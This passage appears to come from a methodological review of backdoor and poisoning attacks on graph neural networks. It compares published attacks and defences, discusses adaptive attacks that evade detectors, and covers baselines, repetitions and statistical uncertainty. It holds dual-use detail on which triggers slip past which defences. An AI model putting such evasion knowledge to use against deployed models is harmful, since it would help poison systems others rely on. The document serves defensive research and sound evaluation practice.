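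Pan and colleagues also give a proof that any effective attack makes poisoned nodes less similar to their neighbours, on average, than clean nodes are. The proof assumes that the direction in which an attacker must push a node conflicts, on average, with its neighbourhood. An attacker might choose nodes for which this is false, so the proof does not rule out an attack that evades CoGBD. In their measurements on OGB-arxiv, similarity averages 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for nodes poisoned by SPEAR, but on Flickr the averages are nearly equal, at 0.32 and 0.31.

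### Which attacks have met which defences

The table combines these papers' results for the four common datasets. Each range runs from the lowest remaining success rate to the highest, and RIGBD's ranges include the later reruns. "Tested" marks a result from outside a paper's main tables. A dash means these papers' main results include no such test.

| Attack | RIGBD | DShield | PRAETORIAN | CoGBD |
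|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 0–71% | 0–36% | 0–0.9% | – |
| GTA | 0–95% | 0.5–0.9% | 0–0.4% | 0–0.9% |
| UGBA | 0–95% | 0–3.5% | 0–3.7% | 0–2.9% |
| DPGBA | 0–96% | Tested | 0–2.2% | 0–0.1% |
| GCBA and PerCBA (clean-label) | – | 0–8.1% | – | – |
| Clean-label UGBA and DPGBA | – | – | Up to 18% | – |
| SPEAR | 62–100% | – | – | 0–7.3% |
| ChemBack (molecules) | Reduced | Reduced | – | – |
| BadGCL (continual learning) | Tested | – | – | – |

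Thirteen of the fourteen empty cells are in the last five rows. Nearly all the defences have been tested against the same four older attacks, which their designers already knew. SPEAR is the only newer attack with a full set of results against RIGBD, and it defeats RIGBD on every dataset. DShield might stop SPEAR because DShield checks which features the model relies on, but neither of the 2026 defence papers includes DShield in its main comparison.

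The last two rows are from other settings. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) introduces ChemBack, an attack that keeps poisoned molecules chemically plausible, and finds that RIGBD and DShield both lower its success rate but do not eliminate it. The paper also introduces ChemGuard, a chemistry check on molecules before training, which removes much of the apparent effectiveness of attacks that treat molecules as generic graphs. A trigger that looks ordinary to a statistical detector can still break a basic rule of chemistry.

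*BadGCL* (2026) attacks models that learn a series of tasks, and poisons only the first task. It tests the attack against RIGBD, outlier removal and A²GBD, a defence that cleans the graph, and reports that strong cleaning can suppress the attack only by also disrupting normal message passing. It treats DShield separately because it says DShield needs information about the target label. This seems to be a mistake, because Yu and colleagues assume that the defender does not know the target label, and DShield infers it.

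### Redesigning the attack for the defence

Most of the results above come from attacks designed before the defence existed. In an adaptive evaluation, the experimenter redesigns the attack with knowledge of the defence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) evaluated seven popular defences this way, using general graph perturbations rather than backdoors. The defences modified the graph, the architecture or the training. Most of the seven did no better than an undefended model, or only marginally better. Nearly all defences published until then had faced only non-adaptive attacks.

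The same process happens more slowly in backdoor research. UGBA was in effect an adaptive attack on Prune, and DPGBA was one on outlier removal, so redesigning an attack does not seem especially hard for people who understand the defence.

The main experiments on RIGBD and CoGBD include no attack redesigned to evade those defences. DShield and PRAETORIAN were each tested against five attacks that their papers call adaptive. Three of the five used on DShield only combine existing attacks with different target classes. The other two, AdaDA and AdaCA, add training terms meant to evade DShield's label-free model and its comparison of features. The table shows these two and three of the five used on PRAETORIAN.

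| Defence | Attack | Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, with defence | ASR, model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DShield | AdaDA (false labels) | Cora | 84.5% | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| DShield | AdaDA (false labels) | PubMed | 88.7% | 32.6% | 40.2% |
| DShield | AdaCA (clean-label) | Cora | 89.9% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| DShield | AdaCA (clean-label) | PubMed | 87.9% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| PRAETORIAN | DPGBA, partial knowledge | Cora | 72.3% | 3.0% | – |
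| PRAETORIAN | DPGBA, full knowledge | Cora | 98.1% | 0.0% | – |
| PRAETORIAN | DPGBA, clean-label, one trigger node | Cora | 53.7% | 18.1% | – |

Even in its worst result, where the triggers still succeeded 32.6% of the time, DShield appears to have removed the backdoor. The last column shows that the same triggers succeed more often against a model with no backdoor, so the remaining successes appear to be ordinary evasion. DShield also lowered clean accuracy under AdaDA by about six points on PubMed and seven on Cora.

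The hardest attack tailored to PRAETORIAN used a single trigger node, which leaves the internal score nothing to measure, and correct labels, which weaken the external score. PRAETORIAN found only 26% of the trigger nodes. The attack was also weaker to begin with, so the attacker gave up some effectiveness to make the triggers harder to detect.

Another test took the opposite approach, using many trigger nodes with random noise in their features. On Cora, some versions still succeeded at least 80% of the time after the defence. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* presents this as part of the attacker's dilemma, because the changes to the graph are conspicuous and usually lower clean accuracy. But PRAETORIAN did not stop these attacks, so a defender would need a second check to detect the conspicuous changes.

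The requirement of five suspicious nodes with the same label may be another weakness. Raising it to 11 on Cora, where the attacker poisons ten nodes, increased the average attack success rate from 0.4% to 46.2% because the defence often did not activate. An attacker who knows the default could poison only four nodes, though whether a backdoor can work with so few probably depends on the dataset.

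### Should adaptive tests be required?

Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that custom adaptive attacks should be the gold standard. A defence's designers can adjust it until it stops the existing attacks, which stay fixed. A low success rate then shows that the defence handles known attacks, but not how well it would withstand an attacker who has read the paper. The code for RIGBD and DShield is public, so an attacker would not need inside information.

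The argument against requiring such tests is that they assume knowledge attackers may not have. Ngo and colleagues leave fully adaptive attacks out of their 2026 benchmark for this reason. Yu and colleagues also assume that the attacker usually does not know the defence, and note that even an attacker who knows how DShield works cannot see the parameters it learns on the poisoned graph. Timing also favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to a trigger before training, and the defender can then choose among several defences or run more than one. For example, Prune might easily defeat a trigger tailored to PRAETORIAN.

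These positions answer different questions. Existing attacks are a fair sample for estimating how often today's attacks would work against a typical defender. But testing a claim that a defence is robust, or that any effective attack must leave the trace the defence is designed to detect, requires a serious attempt to avoid that trace. PRAETORIAN and CoGBD both make claims of this kind, but only PRAETORIAN's main experiments include such an attempt.

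A weak adaptive attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is, and the defence's designers have little incentive to break it. Mujkanovic and colleagues offer an easier first step, a collection of the perturbed graphs from their own attacks that others can run against a new defence. It cannot replace a tailored attack, but it gives every defence the same minimum test. A similar collection of poisoned graphs, including some made to evade RIGBD, DShield, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD, would let researchers fill many of the empty cells above with little effort.

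### Stealth against a list of detectors, on a date

"DPGBA is stealthy" is too vague to be judged true or false. A more precise claim is that in 2024, DPGBA passed six outlier detectors on four datasets, with a GCN as the victim. Its later failures against RIGBD, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD don't make that claim false. Readers can also see from it which tests are missing, such as one that deletes links or compares the averages of single features.

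The date matters because poisoned data can still be in use when newer detectors are published. Someone who planted UGBA triggers in a shared dataset in 2023 could have tested them against Prune, but a company that downloads the dataset in 2026 can scan it with anything published since, and the attacker cannot improve the triggers already in it. Later scans don't help a model that was trained on the dataset in 2023 and never retrained, so its backdoor may still work.

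Claims about defences also need to state which kinds of attack were tested and when those attacks were published. RIGBD's figure of at most 0.34% covers three attacks published by 2024, all of which add trigger nodes. It does not cover SPEAR, which appeared in 2025.

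## Which baselines and how many repetitions does a fair comparison need?

In one test by Dai and colleagues, GTA's success rate on OGB-arxiv rose from 37.4% to 94.8% as the number of poisoned nodes increased. A fair comparison between GTA and a new attack therefore requires both to poison the same number of nodes. Even then, the new attack can score higher because the baseline is weak or the runs were lucky, and both problems have occurred in research on graph attacks.

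### Equal budgets

Dai and colleagues tested GTA and both versions of SBA against GraphSAGE at several budgets on OGB-arxiv. The 160-node row below comes from their main experiment, and the other rows come from a separate test.

| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA | GTA's lead over SBA-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% | 37 points |
| 160 | 0.5% | 6.2% | 55.5% | 49 points |
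| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% | 44 points |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% | 40 points |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% | 28 points |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% | 9 points |

The largest budget is 12% to 15% of all the labelled nodes, which few attackers could control. GTA's trained generator looks like a modest improvement on a random trigger at that budget, but it accounts for nearly all of the attack's success at 160 nodes. An experimenter who tests only one budget can therefore make the gap between the trained generator and a random trigger look large or small by choosing which budget to test.

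Comparing how many poisoned nodes each attack needs for the same success rate can be more informative. SBA-Gen needs 800 to reach 54%, which GTA reaches with about 160. UGBA succeeds 91.0% of the time against GraphSAGE with 160 nodes, and GTA would need roughly 1,700 to match it, judging by the last two rows. Unlike a difference in percentage points, that ratio of about ten isn't limited by how close the success rates are to 100%.

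The attack budget includes trigger size as well as the number of poisoned nodes, and one extra trigger node can give an attack a large advantage. With no defense, UGBA's success rate on OGB-arxiv rises from 83.0% with a one-node trigger to 98.9% with two nodes, and doesn't improve with more.

### Why published figures do not transfer

Across three architectures, GTA averages 75.0% on OGB-arxiv in Dai and colleagues' main experiment, which poisoned 160 nodes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report an average of 92.5% with 565 poisoned nodes. When each architecture is considered separately, the larger budget does not seem to explain the difference.

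| Victim model | Dai and colleagues, 160 nodes | Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 565 nodes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.2% | 83.6% | 8.4 points |
| GraphSAGE | 55.5% | 99.6% | 44.1 points |
| GAT | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0 points |
| Average | 75.0% | 92.5% | 17.5 points |

GraphSAGE accounts for more than four-fifths of the increase in the average. On Dai and colleagues' curve, GTA's success rate against GraphSAGE should be about 77% with 565 poisoned nodes, and it is only 94.8% even with 2,400. Something other than the budget must have changed, such as the tuning or the code. The two GAT figures match, including their standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the later one may not be a new measurement.

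The problem remains even when the budgets match. Both papers poison ten nodes on Cora, but GTA's success rate against a GCN is 98.9 ± 0.8% in the first and 94.6 ± 1.6% in the second. That gap is about five times its standard error, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

A success rate can also be misdescribed when a later paper reuses it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduce the outlier problem with a small table of attacks on PubMed, which they describe as five runs on a GCN. The undefended success rates are 30.4% for SBA-Samp, 32.0% for SBA-Gen, 86.6% for GTA and 92.3% for UGBA. All four exactly match the averages over three architectures and 15 runs that Dai and colleagues published a year earlier. In their own detailed results for a GCN, Zhang, Lin and colleagues report 36.5%, 36.1%, 88.8% and 93.1%. The rates in the small table most likely came from the earlier paper,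 without their original description.

Two of the copied averages look doubtful. Dai and colleagues' separate results for the three architectures average 92.2% for GTA and 97.4% for UGBA, about five points above the headline figures. A paper that used the headline figure for UGBA as a baseline could claim an improvement of several points without having a better attack. Rerunning every attack in one set-up avoids these problems, provided the older attacks are tuned as much as the new one. Both papers report tuning all the attacks on the validation set.

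### What each simple baseline isolates

A graph backdoor attack usually combines several ideas, and comparing it with another complete attack cannot show how much each one contributes. A simple baseline replaces one idea with a random choice and keeps the rest unchanged.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random trigger | Poisoned nodes, labels and trigger size | The value of designing the trigger |
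| Random placement | Trigger design, labels and budget | The value of choosing which nodes to poison |
| Random label flips | Number of labels changed to the target class | The value of having triggers in the training data |

SBA-Samp is the random-trigger baseline. In Dai and colleagues' tests, SBA and GTA both poison randomly chosen nodes, so the difference between their results comes almost entirely from the trigger. The difference between SBA and UGBA is harder to interpret because UGBA also selects which nodes to poison.

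Dai and colleagues tested UGBA's node selection by comparing the full attack with a version that poisons random nodes. On PubMed and OGB-arxiv, the full attack succeeded more often, and its success rate varied much less from run to run. This is better evidence for the selection step than their comparison with GBAST, which poisons central nodes with many links but also uses a different trigger. Against a GCN on PubMed, UGBA succeeded 96.3% of the time and GBAST 55.1%. Dai and colleagues credit the difference to their node selection, but it could also come from the trigger.

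Choosing carefully which nodes to poison seems to matter less when the budget is large. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA poisons 565 random nodes and still succeeds 95.1% of the time. Dai and colleagues likewise found that UGBA's lead over older attacks was widest at small budgets.

The third baseline, which both papers omit, is to relabel the same number of random training nodes as the target class, attach no triggers before training, and then attach triggers to the test nodes as usual. False labels alone can bias a model towards the target class, and on Cora the training set has ten false labels and only 220 to 280 correct ones. If the attack succeeded nearly as often under this control, the model would not have learned the trigger. The control complements the test on an unpoisoned model, which has neither triggers nor false labels in its training data. It is not useful for clean-label attacks, which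 change no labels.

### When leading attacks did no better than random flips

Random label flips have already matched or beaten some attacks in the neighbouring field of label poisoning, where the attacker changes some training labels, but not the graph, to make the model less accurate overall. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) re-examined three such attacks in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* and found six flaws in how earlier papers had tested them.

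| Earlier practice | Replacement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set much larger than the training set, such as 500 nodes against 140 | Two sets of equal size | Tuning becomes noisier, as it would be in practice |
| No standard deviation across splits | Mean and standard deviation over ten splits | Readers can see how much the split matters |
| Only undefended models | Models designed for noisy labels as well | Some of these models resist the attacks somewhat |
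| Equal numbers of training nodes from each class | Random training nodes | Trained attacks do up to 17 points less damage |
| Default settings for the victim model | Tuning over 20 settings | Attacks do less damage, especially at large budgets |
| Correct labels in the validation set | Poisoned labels there too | All attacks do more damage |

Some of these corrections favour the attacker. A defender with a clean validation set could train on it and ignore the poisoned data, so Lingam and colleagues let the attacker poison every available label. The defender then splits those labels into training and validation sets in ten different ways.

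Lingam and colleagues applied the corrections one after another to an attack called LFK on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 nodes. With all the corrections in place, the attack did about 9 points less damage on average across four models. Switching to random training nodes had the largest effect, followed by tuning. They report the same pattern in further comparisons, but that does not justify subtracting 9 points from the results of published attacks in general.

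Tuning the target model alone removed the advantage of MG, which its designers had presented as the strongest attack. When the attacker changed 5% or 15% of the training labels in Cora-ML (about 7 or 21 labels), MG did no more damage to a tuned GCN than random label flips did. Lingam and colleagues found the same with other models and datasets. MG uses gradients to select nodes but always assigns them the highest-numbered wrong class. Class numbers are arbitrary, so some of MG's earlier success may have depended on how the classes were numbered.

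If an attack does no better than random flips, that is evidence about that attack and doesn't show that the threat is small. On a very small version of Cora-ML, Lingam and colleagues tried every possible flip and found that the most damaging one cut a GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%. Their two new attacks also did up to 8 points more damage than the strongest earlier one, so the earlier attacks had missed much of the possible damage.

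The random baseline needs the same restrictions as the attack. LFK only swaps labels between the two most common classes, and Lingam and colleagues prove that random flips between two classes lower accuracy more than random flips among all classes. LFK's advantage over an unrestricted random baseline would therefore reflect this restriction as well as its choice of nodes. In a backdoor experiment, the random flips should likewise all change labels to the target class.

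### A naive baseline in a large benchmark

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, made similar corrections on a much larger scale. They studied evasion and poisoning attacks that add or remove a few links around one node to make the model misclassify it. These attacks have no trigger or target class, so any wrong prediction counts as a success.

The benchmark covers six published attacks and one naive baseline, four ordinary architectures, nine defended models and six datasets. Each attack may change one to five links. For every dataset except OGB-arxiv, Ngo and colleagues draw five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and run each experiment three times per split. They tune the victim models and the attackers' surrogates in the same way, on the validation nodes of a clean graph. For the GCN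 victim alone, they compare 2,187 combinations of settings on each split.

Ngo and colleagues count 453,461 experiments, each of which trains one model. The total should be about 439,000, because theirs includes 14,151 from a column that lists the number of settings, not additional runs. More than three-quarters of the experiments were for tuning. A typical result in the benchmark comes from 15 runs, so the large total does not make any single comparison unusually precise. On OGB-arxiv they could manage only one split and three runs, and most of the attacks and models did not finish within the 120-hour limit.

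Each run attacks 50 test nodes that the victim model classifies correctly. Ten have the most links, ten the fewest, and ten are a random choice. The remaining twenty have the highest and lowest margins, ten of each. A node's margin is the score of its true class *y* minus the highest score of any other class:

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c$$

If a model gives a node's true class a score of 0.5 and the runner-up 0.4, its margin on that node is 0.1, and a small perturbation could change its prediction.

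The naive baseline, L¹D-RND, decides at random whether each change adds or removes a link. To add a link, it samples nodes at random and picks the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and picks the one whose surroundings have the largest feature values. It trains no surrogate and calculates no gradients. The table gives the share of target nodes misclassified after one change in the evasion tests. GNNGuard is a defended model that gives little weight to links between dissimilar nodes.

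| Dataset | Victim | Naive baseline | Six published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 13.2% | 26.3–32.1% |
| Cora | GNNGuard | 6.3% | 6.7–8.4% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 15.2% | 23.5–34.5% |
| CiteSeer | GNNGuard | 4.7% | 3.1–4.7% |
| PubMed | GCN | 10.9% | 29.6–35.9% |
| PubMed | GNNGuard | 6.5% | 2.5–4.3% |

Against an ordinary GCN, the published attacks succeeded about twice as often as the naive attack or more. Against GNNGuard, they had almost no advantage, and on PubMed the naive attack had the highest success rate. Across defended models on these three datasets, the naive attack came first in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. It did best against GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered copies of the data, where it won 26 of 30 comparisons.

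One plausible reason is that the published attacks are optimised against an undefended surrogate, and a defended victim responds to different changes. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that defences are designed for optimised attacks and generalise badly to simple ones. Backdoors showed a similar pattern under the outlier filter, where SBA's random triggers kept working after UGBA's optimised ones had failed. Defended tests therefore need a random baseline too.

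L¹D-RND is still not completely random, because it is biased toward nodes with many links. Ngo and colleagues compared it with an attack that changes links purely at random. L¹D-RND did better in 84% of settings, by about 5 points on average. The purely random attack measures the effect of arbitrary changes, and the gap between the two shows how much L¹D-RND's two rules of thumb add. A gradient-based attack should beat both, especially since it takes far longer to run. Attacking 50 nodes on Cora with one change each took L¹D-RND 0.17 seconds, while the published attacks Nettack and PR-BCD took 20 and 159 seconds.

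Defences also need a simple baseline, such as a model that ignores links. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes, no attack changed any of GNNGuard's predictions. The defence had removed every link in the graph, so changes to links had no effect. A model that ignores links would be just as robust, and it would also be immune to any backdoor whose trigger consists of added neighbours. A defence against such backdoors is useful only if it is more accurate than that model on clean nodes.

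### Well-connected nodes and tuned victims

The choice of test nodes often changed the results more than the choice of attack did. Earlier papers usually followed the Nettack evaluation and attacked ten nodes with high margins, ten with low margins and twenty at random. When Ngo and colleagues also selected some nodes by their number of links, success rates fell by 9.8 points on average. The fall was about 7 points on Cora, 7.5 on CiteSeer and 15 on PubMed, and it reached 27 in individual settings.

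Nodes with many links were responsible. Their misclassification rates on these three datasets ranged from 5% to 28% in the poisoning tests, even though the models had no defence. The next table shows average results for three of the stronger attacks across four ordinary architectures in the evasion tests.

| Links of the attacked node | Misclassified, Cora | Misclassified, CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
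| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The decline is uneven. On Cora, the rate rises back to 47% for nodes with 12 links, but with a standard deviation of 41 points, probably because such nodes are rare.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations which ignore how many links a node has overstate both the strength of the attacks and the fragility of GNNs. That is true for hubs, but their 50 nodes are not a representative sample either. A fifth of them are the best-connected nodes in the test set, and such nodes make up a tiny share of a real graph, so their benchmark's overall average does not estimate the risk to a typical node. The rates for each group are more useful because a reader can weight them to suit another graph.

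Backdoor experiments have the opposite bias. They usually attack randomly chosen nodes, so on Cora, where the average node has about four links, hubs (nodes with many links) contribute almost nothing to the success rate. Triggers probably work less well on hubs. If a model averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, one trigger node supplies a third of the result for a node that had one link, but less than 1% for a node that had 100. A trigger with extreme feature values could make up for this, but would be easier to detect. Dai and colleagues report a single average over all attacked nodes, so readers cannot tell whether UGBA works on the accounts or papers with the most connections.

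Tuning the victim model also changed the results, by 5.2 points on average and in either direction. On Cora and CiteSeer, the tuned models were mostly easier to attack. SGA, which limits its search to the part of the graph around the target, gained about 15 points against GIN in the poisoning tests. On PubMed, tuned GraphSAGE models were harder to attack, and Nettack lost up to 18.5 points. The naive baseline lost about 9 points on average against tuned GIN and GraphSAGE models, so it would have looked even better in an untuned benchmark.

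Lingam and colleagues, by contrast, found that tuning consistently weakened label poisoning. The results are compatible because the tuning happened at different times. Lingam and colleagues tuned after the attacker had changed the labels, which favored settings that resisted the false labels. Ngo and colleagues tuned on the clean graph, where robust settings had no advantage.

Tuning the victim model can't be relied on to prevent backdoors, whether the validation nodes are clean or partly poisoned. A backdoored model behaves normally on clean nodes, so validation accuracy does little to help the defender choose a setting that fails to learn the trigger. If the attacker has poisoned some validation nodes too, tuning would favor the settings that learn the trigger best. Dai and colleagues describe tuning the attacks but not the victim models, so it is unclear how well UGBA would work against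 a carefully tuned GNN.

The benchmark's numbers do not apply to backdoors, because a backdoor attacker has to move a node into one particular class, adds new nodes with features the attacker chooses, and uses the same poisoned model for every later target. The ranking of attacks does not apply either, and it varies even within the benchmark. Nettack was the strongest attack on the three citation networks, where linked nodes tend to share a class, and second worst on the two Wikipedia networks, where they often do not. The benchmark's method does apply to backdoors, because a success rate on a graph depends on the test nodes, the victim's settings and the split, whatever the attacker's goal.

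### Where the variation comes from

The benchmark's use of several splits follows two older papers. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur et al., 2018) studied node classification and, according to Ngo and colleagues, showed that the choice of split significantly changes how models rank. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica et al., 2020) did similar work for graph classification. Errica also worked on the 2026 benchmark. Ngo and colleagues follow the 2020 paper in strictly separating the choice of a model's settings, which may use only the training and validation data, from the estimate of its performance on test data. The estimate is averaged over several random splits.

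A fair comparison needs more than one split. On Cora, the split determines which 220 to 280 nodes have labels, which nodes are available for tuning, and which 270 or so nodes the experimenter attacks. If the labelled nodes from one class happen to be unusual, the model will do poorly on that class however many times the experimenter repeats the training on that split.

The seed has a different effect. It fixes the model's initial weights and the random steps of training, so two seeds on the same split give two models trained on the same data. With *K* splits and *R* runs on each, the standard error of the average is roughly

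$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{split}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{KR}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{split}}$ is the standard deviation between splits and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the standard deviation between runs on one split. Suppose these are 6 points and 3 points. Fifteen runs on one split have a standard error of 6.0 points, three runs on each of five splits have 2.8, and one run on each of 15 splits has 1.7. All three designs train 15 models.

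The first design also makes the standard error easy to underestimate. Its 15 results would differ by only about 3 points, so an experimenter who ignored the split would calculate a standard error of 0.8 points, when the real one is nearly eight times larger.

Backdoor experiments also vary in other ways. GTA and DPGBA choose the nodes to poison at random, and Dai and colleagues' test of random placement suggests that this choice affects the result. The trigger generator also has its own random seed. If all the sources of variation change in every run, the overall spread is still a fair measure of how much the result would vary, but it doesn't show which source contributes most. Dai and colleagues do not say whether each of their five runs uses a new split, so it is unclear whether their ± figures include the effect of the split.

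The target class is a separate problem because experiments usually fix it, as Dai and colleagues do with class 0. Repeating the experiment with the same target class doesn't show how that choice affects the results, and it leaves the other 39 classes in OGB-arxiv untested. Some classes are probably harder to target than others, since they differ in size and in how closely they resemble the rest. An attacker would care about one particular class, so separate results for several target classes would be more useful than an average.

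The computation needed for extra runs is a serious obstacle for some graph attacks, but for most backdoors it is a weak reason to skip them. Dai and colleagues trained UGBA's trigger generator on OGB-arxiv in 41.8 seconds, so 50 repetitions would take about 35 minutes, plus the time to train the victim models.

### One gap, worked through

On Cora with a GAT victim and no defence, Zhang, Lin and colleagues report a success rate of 47.1 ± 18.0% for SBA-Gen and 37.5 ± 8.7% for SBA-Samp, each from five runs. The two attacks differ only in where the trigger's features come from. SBA-Gen appears 9.6 points better.

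If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{18.0^2}{5} + \frac{8.7^2}{5}} \approx 8.9$$

The gap is therefore barely larger than its standard error. Allowing for the small number of runs and the unequal spreads, its 95% confidence interval is about −12 to +32 points, so SBA-Gen could be far better than SBA-Samp or clearly worse. If the ± figures are already standard errors, the standard error of the gap is 20 points and the comparison is even less informative.

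The earlier paper, by Dai and colleagues, adds little independent evidence. In the same setting, it reports 47.1 ± 18.0% for SBA-Gen, identical to the later paper's figure, and 36.8 ± 8.7% for SBA-Samp. At least the SBA-Gen figure appears to be the same measurement in both papers, so pooling them would count some runs twice.

The number of runs needed depends on the spread and on the size of the gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the usual 5% level, each attack needs roughly

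$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. For SBA-Gen and SBA-Samp that comes to about 34 runs each. The formula is slightly optimistic when the answer is small.

Five runs are enough to support some of the larger claims. In the same experiment, GTA succeeds 84.1 ± 3.8% of the time, 37 points above SBA-Gen, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 15 to 59 points. GTA clearly succeeds more often, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. If both attacks ran on the same splits and targeted the same nodes, comparing them split by split would usually give a narrower interval, because a difficult split would lower both success rates. That comparison requires the result of every run, not just the mean and standard deviation.

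A mean can also be far from the result of every run. GTA's success rate against GAT on Flickr is 66.2 ± 34.9%. Three runs near 90% and two near 30% would give about the same figures. Such a backdoor would work well in most runs and mostly fail in the others, which is different from working on two-thirds of the nodes every time.

A misprinted standard deviation can make weak results look strong. Ngo and colleagues give the naive baseline's success rate against a GCN on Cora as 13.20 ± 0.04 in a summary table but 13.20 ± 4.33 in a detailed one. The summary table evidently prints the averages as percentages and the GCN rows' standard deviations as fractions. In its row for GCN on Cora, PR-BCD has the highest rate, 32.1%, followed by Nettack at 29.6%. A standard deviation of 0.04 points would put that order beyond doubt, but the real values are 4 or 5 points, so the 2.5-point gap is only about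 one and a half times its standard error, even if all 15 runs count as independent. The runs share five splits, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Fifteen runs over three architectures

The headline figures in both attack papers pool five runs on each of three architectures, so the 15 runs differ in architecture as well as by chance, unlike repetitions of one experiment. In the earlier paper, GTA's average of 75.0% on OGB-arxiv happens to match its result on GCN, but it is 19 points below the result on GAT and 19 points above the result on GraphSAGE.

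The right standard error depends on what is being estimated. For the average over exactly these three architectures, only the spread within each group of five runs matters, and the standard error is about 0.5 points. For GTA's performance against GNNs in general, the experiment has three observations, one per architecture, and the standard error is about 11 points. The corresponding 95% interval runs from 27% to beyond 100%, so it excludes very little, and it is valid only if the three architectures are a random sample of those in use. Treating all 15 runs as repetitions gives a standard error of 4.3 points, which is too large for the first estimate and too small for the second.

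More seeds would shrink the first standard error but barely change the second. Fifty runs on each architecture would measure GTA's success against GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT very precisely, but a company that uses a fourth architecture would learn almost nothing more about GTA's success against its own model.

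## Why do rankings of attacks change with the architecture?

Architectures combine a node's neighbours by different rules, so the same trigger attached to the same node can influence one model much more than another. An attack that works best with one rule may rank lower when the victim model uses a different one.

### How much weight one trigger node gets

One GCN layer gives node *v* the new vector

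$$h_v' = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}\, W h_u\right)$$

where $d_v$ is the number of links of *v*, *W* is a matrix of learned weights, and *σ* is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The +1 terms are there because each node counts as its own neighbour.

GraphSAGE, in the version that averages, keeps the node's own vector separate:

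$$h_v' = \sigma\left(W\left[\,h_v \;\Vert\; \frac{1}{d_v}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\right]\right)$$

The double bar joins two vectors end to end. GAT replaces the fixed weights with learned ones:

$$h_v' = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \alpha_{vu}\, W h_u\right), \qquad \alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{k \in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\exp(e_{vk})}$$

The score $e_{vu}$ comes from a small learned function of the two nodes' vectors.

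Suppose an attacker uses a trigger of three interlinked nodes and links one of them to a test node with four neighbours. The test node now has five links and the attached trigger node has three. The GCN gives that trigger node a weight of 1/√(6 × 4), or 0.20, and GraphSAGE's average gives it 1/5, which is also 0.20. If the test node had 100 neighbours, the weight would be 1/√(102 × 4), or 0.05, in the GCN and 1/101, or 0.01, in GraphSAGE.

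| Architecture | Weight, 4 neighbours | Weight, 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| GraphSAGE, within the neighbour average | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| GAT, all scores equal | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| GAT, trigger's score 3 higher than the rest | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| GAT, trigger's score 3 lower than the rest | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

A GCN's weights need not add up to 1, so the trigger node's weight of 0.05 may be less of an advantage over GraphSAGE than it looks. The trigger node supplies about 1% of the total weight if the 100 neighbours have four links each (0.044 per neighbour), and about 5% if they have 100 links each (0.01 per neighbour).

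The trigger's influence varies most in GAT because training determines the attention scores. With a high score, the trigger can outweigh the other neighbours of even a fairly well-connected node, while a low score can make the attack nearly useless. GIN sums the features of a node's neighbours, so a trigger node always has a weight of 1, though a hub's other neighbours together contribute more.

This calculation covers only one layer, but the victim models in these tests usually have two. In a two-layer GCN without the non-linear step, the three trigger nodes together get a weight of about 0.20 on the node with four neighbours. More than half of that comes from the two trigger nodes that are not directly linked to it. The calculation also ignores the size of the trigger's features and the learned matrix *W*, which training on poisoned nodes can adapt to the trigger. It also leaves out neighbour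 sampling, which GraphSAGE may use. If GraphSAGE samples 10 of the hub's 101 neighbours, it includes the trigger node only about one time in ten, but gives it a weight of 0.10 when it does.

### Results for one architecture at a time

Zhang, Lin and colleagues present averages over three architectures as their main results, but they also report each architecture separately. These are their success rates without a defence, each from five runs.

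| Dataset | Victim | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 94.6 ± 1.6% | 98.3 ± 0.1% | 97.7 ± 1.4% |
| Cora | GraphSAGE | 96.0 ± 3.3% | 92.7 ± 2.1% | 95.3 ± 1.5% |
| Cora | GAT | 84.1 ± 3.8% | 94.3 ± 1.4% | 97.1 ± 1.7% |
| PubMed | GCN | 88.8 ± 1.7% | 93.1 ± 1.3% | 92.3 ± 1.8% |
| PubMed | GraphSAGE | 89.0 ± 6.4% | 90.2 ± 1.0% | 91.8 ± 1.3% |
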